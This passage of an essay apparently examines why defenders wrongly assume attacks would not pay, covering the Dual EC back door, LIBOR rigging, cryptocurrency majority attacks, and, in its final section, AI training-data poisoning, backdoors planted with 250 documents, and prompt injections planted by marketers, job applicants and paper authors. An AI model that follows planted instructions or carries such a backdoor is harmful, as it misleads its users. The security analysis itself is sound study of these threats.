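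A change to the standard in March 2007 also looks suspicious. The 2006 version let users mix in extra data between outputs, which often broke the link an eavesdropper needed, and the revision restored it. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) offers the theory that the NSA noticed the broken link and persuaded NIST to restore it. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state. That is a real security goal, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to achieve it.

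NSA officials have given an innocent explanation. Richard George, a former technical director of the agency's defensive branch, said in 2014 that he had wanted Dual EC in the standard for the NSA's own use and had expected nobody else to adopt it. "It makes no sense for anybody to go there", he said. In a 2015 letter, Michael Wertheimer, the agency's director of research, called the NSA's failure to drop Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable" and mentioned the cost to the Defense Department of replacing it. Green, who quotes the letter in *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, warns there that with such back doors "you never really get absolute proof".

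George's account would explain why the NSA wanted its own points in the standard. But it fits badly with the reported payment to RSA, which put Dual EC into products that other people used, and with the instruction to Johnson not to discuss a safer Q. A deliberate back door explains all of this much better.

### A second attacker

In October 2008 the American company Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. Businesses and governments used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between sites. Bloomberg reports that the Defense Department had made including Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers already knew of the suspected back door. Juniper Networks (2020) told members of Congress that it had followed NIST's standards.

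Juniper claimed two safeguards. It used its own Q, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that neither worked as Juniper described. Their later account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explains that a programming error made the software skip the second generator, so raw Dual EC output left the device. The same 2008 release lengthened the random numbers that the firewall sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32, which was enough for the attack. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Nobody outside the company knows how Juniper generated its Q, or whether anyone had the matching *d*.

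In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers until December 2015. Anyone who knew the new *d*, presumably the intruder, could record traffic and decrypt it without interfering with it. To confirm this, the researchers put their own point into a real NetScreen device and decrypted its connections. Testing the output could not have exposed the change, because numbers produced with the new Q looked as random as before.

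Juniper blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". Bloomberg, citing two people involved in the company's investigation and an internal document, named APT 5, a group it linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence, and CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible or what the attackers had read.

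The intruder had far less work to do than the designers of Dual EC. According to Green, changing 32 bytes was enough. Such a small edit could give the intruder access to customers' encrypted traffic only because Dual EC was already there. Adding a similar back door to software that had none would usually take far larger changes, which reviewers would be more likely to notice. Juniper told Congress that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion, but that may be true only of the break-in itself.

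The NSA uses the term "nobody but us" for access that only it can use. Keeping *d* secret did not guarantee such access, because an intruder could change the points to ones whose *d* they knew. An assessor who considered only whether the NSA would want to read Juniper's traffic would have missed this second attacker, who had less work to do because someone else had already created the opening.

American military agencies were among Juniper's customers, so the back door may have exposed them too. The people who thought the back door was a foolish idea may have been right, although nobody outside the NSA can weigh the damage against the intelligence the agency gained. But it was a mistake to infer that the NSA would not try it, because agencies sometimes do foolish things, especially when they underestimate the risk.

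Juniper's first repair, in December 2015, restored its original Q and left Dual EC in place. The company didn't promise to remove the generator until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

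## Attacks that pay in another market: LIBOR and cryptocurrencies

Whoever altered Juniper's firewalls presumably wanted to read the traffic passing through them. Some attackers instead profit only from a contract or trade whose value depends on the system they interfere with. Well-documented examples involve LIBOR, for decades the world's main interest-rate benchmark, and several smaller cryptocurrencies.

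### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, just after 11 a.m., a panel of banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2008), in *What's in a number?*, put the contracts that depended on LIBOR at around $300 trillion. Most were swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that moves with LIBOR.

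The banks didn't have to borrow or lend at the rates they reported, so the British Bankers' Association (BBA), which ran LIBOR, needed protection against false reports. Sixteen banks reported a rate for dollars. The BBA's system discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight, a method known as trimming. A bank that reported an absurd rate therefore had no more influence than one that reported a rate just extreme enough to be discarded.

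The BBA also published each bank's figure under that bank's name. MacKenzie wrote that the figures were available on more than 300,000 terminals about 45 minutes after the banks sent them in. One banker pointed out to him, with suspicion, a bank that had lowered its figure by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) when no other bank had. A bank that kept cheating risked losing its place on the panel. It seemed that one bank could move LIBOR very little, and that others would notice if it tried.

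But a very small move can be worth a lot of money. Suppose one of the eight banks in the average lowers its figure by 2 basis points and stays among the eight. LIBOR falls by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 basis points. For a trader with a three-month position of $100 billion, that is worth

$100 billion × 0.000025 × ¼ year = $625,000.

Trimming limits the effect without removing it. Suppose the bank would honestly report 5.00 per cent, and the highest of the four discarded low figures is 4.98. If the bank reports 4.90 instead, its figure drops out of the average and 4.98 takes its place. LIBOR again falls by 0.25 basis points. Reporting 4.50 would not lower it any further, but the trader has already made $625,000. The rules limited how far one bank could move the rate, but not how much a trader could bet on it.

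### Three defences in 2008

In the spring of 2008 the Wall Street Journal questioned whether LIBOR was accurate. MacKenzie reports that an analyst at Citigroup thought three-month dollar LIBOR should have been 30 basis points higher. The main suspicion was that banks were reporting low rates to hide how much trouble they had borrowing during the credit crisis, and traders' profits were a lesser part of the argument.

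The BBA said that LIBOR remained reliable even in a financial crisis (*Libor scandal*, an archived encyclopaedia article). Its chief executive, Angela Knight, said that LIBOR had "stood the test of time" (Professional Adviser's *BBA plans to strengthen LIBOR*). After a consultation, the BBA ruled out major changes because the banks and dealers it had asked were generally happy (*No changes to Libor, says BBA*). Some of those banks were under suspicion themselves, so their satisfaction was weak evidence that LIBOR was reliable.

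In private, the BBA was less sure. In April 2008, draft recommendations for its board proposed a "carrot and stick" approach to getting accurate figures. Knight wrote that if the banks moved together, "no one bank needs to be out of line". The BBA later dropped the plan, according to *Hayes trial hears BBA ditched plan to stop Libor 'low-balling'*.

Gyntelberg and Wooldridge, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gave a more careful defence in *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil* (2008). They wrote that a bank might profit from a false figure through its derivatives, contracts such as swaps whose value depends on another price or rate. They also warned that trimming could fail if banks colluded. But they concluded that the available data did not support the idea that banks had manipulated their figures for profit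 in late 2007, and that trimming seemed to have minimised the effect of any attempts. This ruled out a large distortion, but not attempts by traders to manipulate the rate.

Part of their evidence came from Eurodollar futures, which are bets on dollar LIBOR. In the third quarter of 2007, banks and other commercial traders had, on balance, sold unusually many of these futures. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge reasoned that these traders would have gained from a lower LIBOR, whereas LIBOR rose. This appears to be backwards, because the price of the future is 100 minus the rate, so a seller gains when LIBOR rises. The rise is therefore no evidence that the banks were honest. It doesn't show that they pushed the rate up either, since a credit crisis had just begun and could also explain it.

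They also used a different statistical method to recalculate LIBOR from the same figures and got almost the same rate. That test could detect a few odd figures, but not a bias that many banks shared.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) concluded in October 2008 that dollar LIBOR still appeared to accurately measure what a typical creditworthy bank paid for unsecured loans (*Global Financial Stability Report*, "Is the LIBOR Fix Broken?"). Even after the scandal, the IMF (2012) described LIBOR as reasonably accurate most of the time, with a glaring exception just after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

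The IMF may well have been right about the general level of LIBOR. But a trader with a large position can profit if the rate is wrong by a fraction of a basis point on one morning. Comparing LIBOR with other rates could hardly reveal an error that small, since the average gap between dollar LIBOR and a similar New York rate was nearly 7 basis points in late 2007.

The New York Fed's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Credibility of LIBOR* (2008) took a more practical approach, urging the BBA to adopt procedures against "accidental or deliberate misreporting" and suggesting a role for banks' auditors. The Bank of England (2012) later said that nobody at the time had cited evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, but an auditor who read a few weeks of one bank's emails would have found plenty of it.

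### Requests at Barclays

Barclays settled with British and American regulators in June 2012. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the bank's derivatives traders began asking the colleagues who reported its rates for high or low figures in January 2005, three years before the BBA's defence. Investigators found at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR, 58 about its euro equivalent, Euribor, and 26 about yen LIBOR. In February 2006 the dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days when Barclays reported a rate.

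On 10 March 2006 a trader asked for a very low three-month figure for the following Monday, when his desk had about $80 billion of contracts that depended on it. He added that he would prefer Barclays to get "kicked out" of the average, which makes sense given how trimming works. That Monday, the colleague who reported the rate wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 and 4.91 per cent. A one-basis-point change in one bank's figure could have lowered LIBOR by at most an eighth of a basis point, worth about $250,000 on $80 billion for three months.

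The attack cost almost nothing. One trader offered coffee in thanks, and a trader at another firm promised a bottle of Bollinger champagne. The threat of public exposure did not stop the traders, who discussed their requests openly at their desks. At least one shouted across the room to check that nobody wanted the rate to go the other way. To people outside the bank, a change of one basis point looked like a difference of opinion.

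The traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, 56 of them about Euribor. The Euribor panel had at least 40 banks. With 28 figures in the average, a 2 basis point change by one bank would move the rate by only about 0.07 basis points, which may be why the traders wanted accomplices. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge had been right that trimming was vulnerable to collusion.

The Authority compared 111 of the traders' requests about dollar LIBOR with the figures Barclays reported. About 70 per cent of the figures were consistent with the request, though some would have been anyway. The Authority concluded that there was a risk of manipulation of the published rates, not that the rates had changed. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), similarly fined Barclays $200 million for *attempted* manipulation and false reports. A dozen firms eventually paid more than $9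 billion in fines, according to Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR*.

Barclays had a second reason to report false rates. From September 2007, its managers told staff to lower the bank's LIBOR figures to avoid press reports that it was short of money. The BBA published each bank's figure to discourage cheating, but publication gave weak banks a reason to understate their rates during the crisis.

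Courts have since largely sided with the traders in the criminal cases. Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, spent time in prison for conspiring to rig the rates. The UK Supreme Court quashed their convictions in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025). Hayes admitted asking for figures that would help his trading, but said he only wanted figures within the range of rates at which a bank could genuinely borrow. His trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a figure influenced by trading advantage could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether the figures were genuine opinions. It added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

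In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders, all formerly of Barclays (Associated Press, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026). Two days later it overturned Christian Bittar's conviction. Bittar had worked at Deutsche Bank (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026).

The Supreme Court's ruling does not change the record of requests. Whether or not the requests were crimes, traders at Barclays thought them worth making nearly every day, even though trimming was supposed to make them pointless.

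### Nakamoto's argument

In 2008, while economists were debating LIBOR, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design for Bitcoin. Bitcoin has no central bank or administrator. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, and the design has to stop participants from rewriting the ledger in their own favour.

Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error. The winner receives new coins and transaction fees. If two versions of the ledger conflict, participants accept the one that took more computing work, which is why the method is known as proof of work. Anyone with more than half of the computing power can therefore outpace everyone else and replace the most recent blocks with their own.

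Such a majority attack lets the attacker take back a payment, which is known as a double spend, but not spend other people's coins, because that requires their private keys. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrencies, and secretly builds another version of the ledger in which the same coins go to an address the attacker controls. The exchange waits for several blocks, accepts the deposit and lets the attacker swap it for another currency and withdraw the money. The attacker then publishes the secret version. If it contains more work than the public one, everyone adopts it, the deposit disappears from the ledger, and the attacker has both the coins and the money.

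Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) considers a "greedy attacker" with more computing power than all the honest participants combined. The attacker could use that power to steal back his own payments or to earn new coins. Nakamoto argued that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", since he would earn more new coins than everyone else put together, while an attack would undermine the value of his own wealth.

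This no-motive argument, of the "would not pay" kind, is a good one for a miner who keeps his savings in bitcoin and expects to go on mining. It is much weaker for someone who rents computers for a day and cashes out immediately. It is weaker still for someone who has a short position, a bet that a price will fall. If a trader borrows a million coins, sells them at $10 each and buys them back at $6 because an attack has lowered the price, the trader makes $4 million before costs.

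### What honest miners must earn

The economist Eric Budish of the University of Chicago turned the problem into a condition in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018). Miners compete for the reward, so they keep adding computers until their spending on each block roughly equals the reward, *R*. An attacker has to match that spending for as long as the attack lasts. If the net cost of an attack is *k* times the reward for one block, and a successful attacker gains *V*, then an attack is unprofitable only when

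*k* × *R* > *V*, or *R* > *V* / *k*.

Suppose an attack costs the equivalent of ten block rewards and could gain $1 million. To make the attack unprofitable, each block must pay miners more than $100,000. At one block every ten minutes, that is more than $14.4 million a day. If the possible gain rises to $100 million, honest miners must receive more than $1.44 billion a day. Users have to pay this every day, even when nobody is planning an attack, because a single successful attack could bring in the whole gain.

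Budish also argued that an attack costs more when miners need special machines that are useless for anything else and the attack would destroy the currency's value. An attacker who owns such machines then loses what they are worth as well as the running costs. But this only deters attackers who care about the loss. A government that wanted to destroy the currency might accept it, and the profit from a large enough short position could cover it.

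Victims might also fight back. In *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues argued that an exchange could rent computing power to restore the original ledger, and that the threat of this could deter an attack. The exchange would have to notice the attack quickly and find enough computers to rent.

### Ethereum Classic, 2019 and 2020

Ethereum Classic split from Ethereum, a much larger cryptocurrency, in 2016. The two used the same mining puzzle at the time of the attacks, so a small share of the computers that normally mined Ethereum could overwhelm Ethereum Classic. Online marketplaces rented out such computing power by the hour.

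In January 2019 the exchange Coinbase reported double spends of 219,500 coins, worth about $1.1 million. A website that tracked rental prices estimated that renting a majority of the network's computing power cost roughly $5,000 an hour. Gate.io, an exchange that lost money, later said that the attacker had returned about $100,000, and speculated that the attack might have been meant as a warning about the weakness. The motive is unclear, because a thief would not usually return money and a double spend is an odd way to give a warning.

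The attack that began on 31 July 2020 looks more like plain theft. Bitquery, which analyses cryptocurrency records, calculated that the attacker spent bitcoin worth about $200,000 on rented computing power and double-spent about 807,000 coins worth $5.6 million, about 28 times as much. The exchange OKEx bore the loss. A second attack within a week took about $1.7 million by Bitquery's estimate, and at the end of August someone replaced more than 7,000 blocks, about two days of the ledger.

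Neither part of Nakamoto's reasoning held here. The attackers had rented the computers, so they did not need to care about future mining income. The attacker at OKEx had already swapped the coins for another cryptocurrency, so their later value did not matter either. In any case, the price of Ethereum Classic fell after the attacks but did not collapse.

### Monero and Qubic, 2025

Monero is a cryptocurrency designed for private payments. Its developers chose a mining puzzle that suits ordinary computer processors, so that owners of specialized machines wouldn't dominate. This also meant that many existing computers could join an attack.

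In 2025 a rival project, Qubic, paid people in its own currency to mine Monero. It sold the Monero they earned and used the proceeds to buy and destroy Qubic coins, which supports their price by making them scarcer. Qubic's founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, announced in advance that the project was seeking a majority of Monero's mining power. On 12 August Qubic said it had succeeded, and a competing version of Monero's ledger replaced six blocks. The exchange Kraken suspended Monero deposits, and later made depositors wait about a day.

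Qubic's claim to have held a majority of Monero's computing power is poorly supported. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) reconstructed Qubic's activity from Monero's ledger and Qubic's own data, and found no sustained majority. During the ten periods that looked like attacks, Qubic's average share was between 23 and 34 per cent.

With some luck, an attacker can replace blocks with less than half of the computing power. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 30 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of reversing a payment after ten more blocks have been added. Qubic tried repeatedly, and in September it replaced 18 blocks in a row and cancelled more than 100 transactions. The danger to Monero was therefore real, even though the headline claim was probably false.

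No one is known to have lost money to a double spend in these episodes. Qubic described the campaign as a demonstration, and it brought a little-known project worldwide publicity. The 2025 study found that Qubic's tactic of holding back blocks so that other miners wasted their work generally earned less Monero than honest mining would have. An assessor who counted only Monero would have concluded that nobody had a reason to use this tactic. Qubic could pay its miners because people were willing to buy its own coin.

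### Why not Bitcoin?

Defenders of Nakamoto's argument can reply that nobody is known to have carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, although it is by far the most valuable target. In June 2014 a single group of miners, GHash.io, briefly had about half of Bitcoin's computing power. It did not rewrite the ledger. Some members left, and the group promised to keep its share below 40 per cent.

Budish gave the best explanation. Since about 2013, miners have needed chips that can only solve Bitcoin's puzzle. An attacker can't rent enough of them, because nearly all are already mining Bitcoin, and buying them would take years and many billions of dollars. An owner who used them to attack would risk making them worthless. Mining rewards are also large. Since April 2024, miners have received about 450 new bitcoins a day, which would be worth $45 million at a price of $100,000 each.

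This supports Nakamoto's conclusion more than the original argument for it. When Bitcoin began operating in 2009, people could mine with an ordinary computer, and Nakamoto's paper does not mention special mining machines. Those machines appeared later and gave miners a stake in Bitcoin that they could not quickly sell. Ethereum Classic's attackers had no such stake, and Monero's developers had kept such machines out. Bitcoin's protection could also weaken. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years, so miners will have less to lose unless fees or the price rise enough to compensate.

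### Payoffs the rules do not limit

Nakamoto compared only sums in bitcoin and left out what an attacker might earn elsewhere. Some defenders of LIBOR did consider outside earnings. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge named the derivatives payoff, and MacKenzie called manipulation to benefit a swaps portfolio the "obvious risk". They trusted trimming and publicity to deal with it, but neither offered much protection against a change of one basis point by a trader with $80 billion at stake.

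Both designs limited what a participant could do, but not how much someone could gain from doing it. The BBA did not control how many swaps a trader held, and Nakamoto could not control how large a deposit an exchange would accept or who would later sell bitcoin short. As with ransomware, a judgement that an attack would not pay can go out of date, here because outsiders have written larger contracts.

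Defenders can often estimate such payoffs without knowing who the attacker is. A bank knows how much its traders gain from each basis point the rate moves, as Barclays' traders did every morning. An exchange knows how much money it will release before it treats a deposit as final, and it can make large depositors wait longer.

Regulators dealt with LIBOR by making the benchmark harder to move. In 2023 the last panel of banks stopped reporting rates for dollar LIBOR, and most new dollar contracts now use a rate calculated from more than $1 trillion of actual overnight loans a day. MacKenzie warned in 2008 that traders can manipulate rates based on real transactions too, but they have to put money into trades to do it, which makes manipulation much more expensive.

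## AI systems: poisoned training data and planted instructions

LIBOR was worth manipulating because so many contracts depended on it. Companies now use AI systems to sort job applications, recommend suppliers and answer questions, so outsiders can gain by changing what those systems do. In 2022, many people who built such systems doubted that anyone would try.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. About half (49.6 per cent) rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2 per cent rated it as high or very high. The study's first title was *Why do so?*

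### "Sufficiently motivated to attempt it"

One attack in the questionnaire was data poisoning, which means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. Participants who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work explained why in their own words, and Grosse and colleagues sorted the replies, some of which gave more than one reason.

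| Reason for dismissing poisoning | Replies | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data | 14 | An insider, or data copied from public sources |
| The attack does not fit how the organisation uses AI | 9 | A change in where the data come from |
| Nobody would carry out the attack | 8 | One person with access and a reason |
| People check the data | 5 | Poison that looks normal |
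| Another defence is in place | 5 | A flaw in that defence |
| The attack is hard | 3 | Better tools or skills |

One of the eight who doubted that anyone would attempt the attack wrote, "we do not think any actor would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it". The word "sufficiently" suggests that this was the "would not pay" form of the no-motive argument.

The most common reason, lack of access, is a claim about capability. It is usually a better argument than lack of motive, because someone who can't reach the data will fail however motivated they are. But it applies only to outsiders. Another participant reported that "partner employees tasked with labeling training data feel threatened by automation", and that they stalled or sabotaged the work and harmed the models. These workers needed no special skill because handling the data was already their job, and their motive was presumably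 to keep that job.

The report of sabotage comes from a single anonymous reply, and an employer could mistake slow or careless work for sabotage. The survey also partly supports the participants who thought an attack unlikely. Although 24 participants said someone had got around their AI systems, only five descriptions clearly matched an attack on machine learning. Two of those five involved self-driving cars misreading images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Other incidents were ordinary computer crime, such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

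### Newer surveys

The same team tested the claim about access in a larger survey between April and July 2023. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71.6 per cent of 271 practitioners said outsiders could not access their training data. Yet about 42 per cent of those practitioners took at least some data from public sources, and about 17 per cent took more than half. A company that copies web pages to a locked server protects its copy, but anyone could have altered the pages beforehand. Almost half of the 271 also built on models trained by another organisation, which someone could have poisoned earlier.

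Grosse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost, but the example of the labelling staff shows how easily a company could overlook a benefit to the attacker.

Later survey evidence is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in cybersecurity tended to worry more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the 2022 survey also found that participants who knew about such attacks were more concerned about them.

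Large companies now mention these attacks in public documents. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the energy company GE Vernova, which requires suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources, partly to protect against poisoning. It also quotes Meta's annual report for 2025, which lists prompt injection among the company's "increased and novel risks". Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its user's instructions. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so these documents show that they know of the attacks, but not how likely they think the attacks are.

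### The price of poisoning

Poisoning seemed to require a lot of resources partly because researchers measured it as a share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues examined one group of 16 papers in 2023. Thirteen assumed the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the data, and the other three assumed more. No protester or marketer could supply a tenth of the text used to train a large language model.

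Carlini (2023), then at Google DeepMind, said in his talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* that there were about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning, a field that includes altering images to fool a classifier, but almost no "real" attacks. In a paper with the same title, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) offered one explanation, which was that earlier researchers had assumed an attacker could change the training data and had not asked how.

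Carlini and colleagues found that poisoning image training data was cheap. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses had since lapsed, so anyone who bought them could supply different pictures. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, would have cost $60.

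The researchers used their own copy of the collection to test whether controlling some of the images would make a trained model misbehave. They replaced 1,000 images whose addresses an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, then trained a model on the result. In 60 per cent of cases, the model misidentified a picture they had chosen in advance. Attempts to make a safety filter wrongly reject a chosen picture succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

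"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes a similar weakness in text from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but developers train models on periodic copies of the site. A false statement that is on the site when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy, even if volunteers soon remove it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the image attack. They searched two collections for addresses whose owner and images had both changed. The only match belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements to anyone who requested an image. The researchers inspected only a sample of the altered sites in the larger collection, but the result supports the participants who doubted that anyone would attack. In 2023 the attack was cheap and practical, but nobody was known to have carried it out. The researchers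 warned the maintainers of ten collections, and six added a way to check that a downloaded image matches the original.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. These documents planted a kind of back door, training the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

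The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The difference from the older way of counting is very large. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data. The largest models in the 2025 study learned from 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, so 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and

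260,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents.

The 250 documents that were enough contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the total.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, so that a phrase made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

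The UK AI Security Institute pointed out that almost anyone can create such material, because language models learn from public internet text. The attack therefore takes few resources. To rule out poisoning for lack of a motive, a developer that trains on the open web would have to be right about the motives of everyone who can publish a web page.

But the researchers wrote that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". They did not test whether a back door planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful assistant, and they called earlier findings on this inconclusive. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the back door. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents to teach. Defenders also have an advantage, because the attacker has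 to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Marketers

Businesses have found a simpler way to influence AI than poisoning its training data. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were planting instructions in AI assistants to make them recommend the companies' products. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different examples from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

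The companies typically offered a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants store facts about their users between conversations, so the instruction could affect answers weeks later.

Microsoft wrote that every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. One of the businesses sold security products. The businesses needed little skill because software for adding such buttons to a website was freely available. Its makers advertised it as a way to get AI systems to cite the site more often.

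The motive had been visible for decades in companies' efforts to push their websites up search rankings, which Microsoft compared to the new practice. When customers began to ask assistants for advice, the same companies had a reason to influence the assistants. They didn't have to intend any damage, and many may have thought of the buttons as ordinary marketing.

Microsoft's count is good evidence of attempts but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. Its researchers showed that an instruction could enter an assistant's memory, but the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases they could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The harm they described was hypothetical, such as a finance director committing millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation, and they did not identify a customer who had bought something for that reason.

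### Job applicants and authors

Job applicants have a similar reason to influence AI systems that read résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés that the recruitment company hireEZ collected over several years. About 1 per cent contained text that software could read but a person could not see. The share jumped in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing because more people applied.

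One per cent is roughly 2,000 résumés, but more than 90 per cent of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction, so probably fewer than 200 applicants tried to instruct an AI system. The other passages were mostly lists of skills or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues count these as prompt injection, a broader use of the term than usual. Hidden skills can also fool older software that only searches for keywords, so some of these applicants may not have been targeting a language model.

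These figures show how many applicants tried to mislead the software, not how many got an interview. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested attacks using invented résumés and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening decision. When he relied on filters to remove suspicious text, 16.7 per cent of the attacks still worked, but none did when he kept the applicant's text strictly separate from the instructions to the model. The test shows that hidden text can change a decision and that employers have an effective defence against the attacks he tried, but it doesn't show how often applicants have succeeded with real employers.

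One of the few known real incidents that Zhang and colleagues list is a 2025 case in which academic authors used prompt injection to manipulate peer review. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers now use AI to help. An author gains directly if a paper is accepted, and hiding an instruction in it takes a few minutes. But the instruction can help only if the reviewer gives the paper to an AI system, the system follows the instruction, and the reviewer accepts the system's verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe reports of such incidents as largely anecdotal, so these are weak evidence that the trick got any paper accepted.

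Before reviewers used AI, hiding an instruction in a paper would have achieved nothing, because no AI would have read it. Authors already had a motive, since they wanted their papers accepted. Reviewers' use of AI gave them a new way to act on it, much as bitcoin gave ransomware attackers a new way to collect money.

### Protesters

Some people want to make AI systems worse, unlike the marketers, applicants and authors, who wanted the systems to keep working but in their favour. In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to place links to faulty material where AI companies' data-collecting programs will find them. Futurism quotes the group's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The group says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that regulation alone can't stop it.

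This group is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody would bother to poison training data. Its goal is the damage itself, so a company that asked how an attacker could make money would have missed the threat. According to Futurism, a member told The Register that people in the group worked for major American AI companies. Nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed this, but if it is true, some of the protesters may have better access than an ordinary website owner, as the labelling staff did.

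A protest against AI companies does not show that every participant in the 2022 survey was wrong. The organisation that trained its model on its own clinical studies, for example, does not collect data from the web, so Poison Fountain can't reach it that way. Companies that do collect web data can no longer dismiss poisoning for lack of a motive, and have to rely on their defences.

It is not known whether Poison Fountain has damaged any model. When Poison Fountain launched, Futurism wrote that it remained to be seen how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could easily remove the material. The 250-document result is a poor guide to its likely effect, because those documents produced one specific response to one phrase and left the models otherwise normal, while the protesters want to make models worse in general. Carlini and colleagues noted that modern models tolerate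 a lot of random error in their training data, so general damage may need far more material.

A related protest has affected an AI system's answers, though perhaps not its training. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai post false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A favourite is that Vice President J.D. Vance died of rabies. In June 2026 the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Vance had infected President Trump and that both men were dead. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributed the answer partly to the activists and partly to the AI's mistakes in combining sources.

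In August 2026, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* put the forum's following at 46,000, although it had existed only since January. Many followers probably just read the jokes. But if one in a hundred posted false material, that would be 460 people, a lot for an attack that some experts in 2022 thought nobody would attempt. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* called poisoning "both an act of protest and a genuine security concern".

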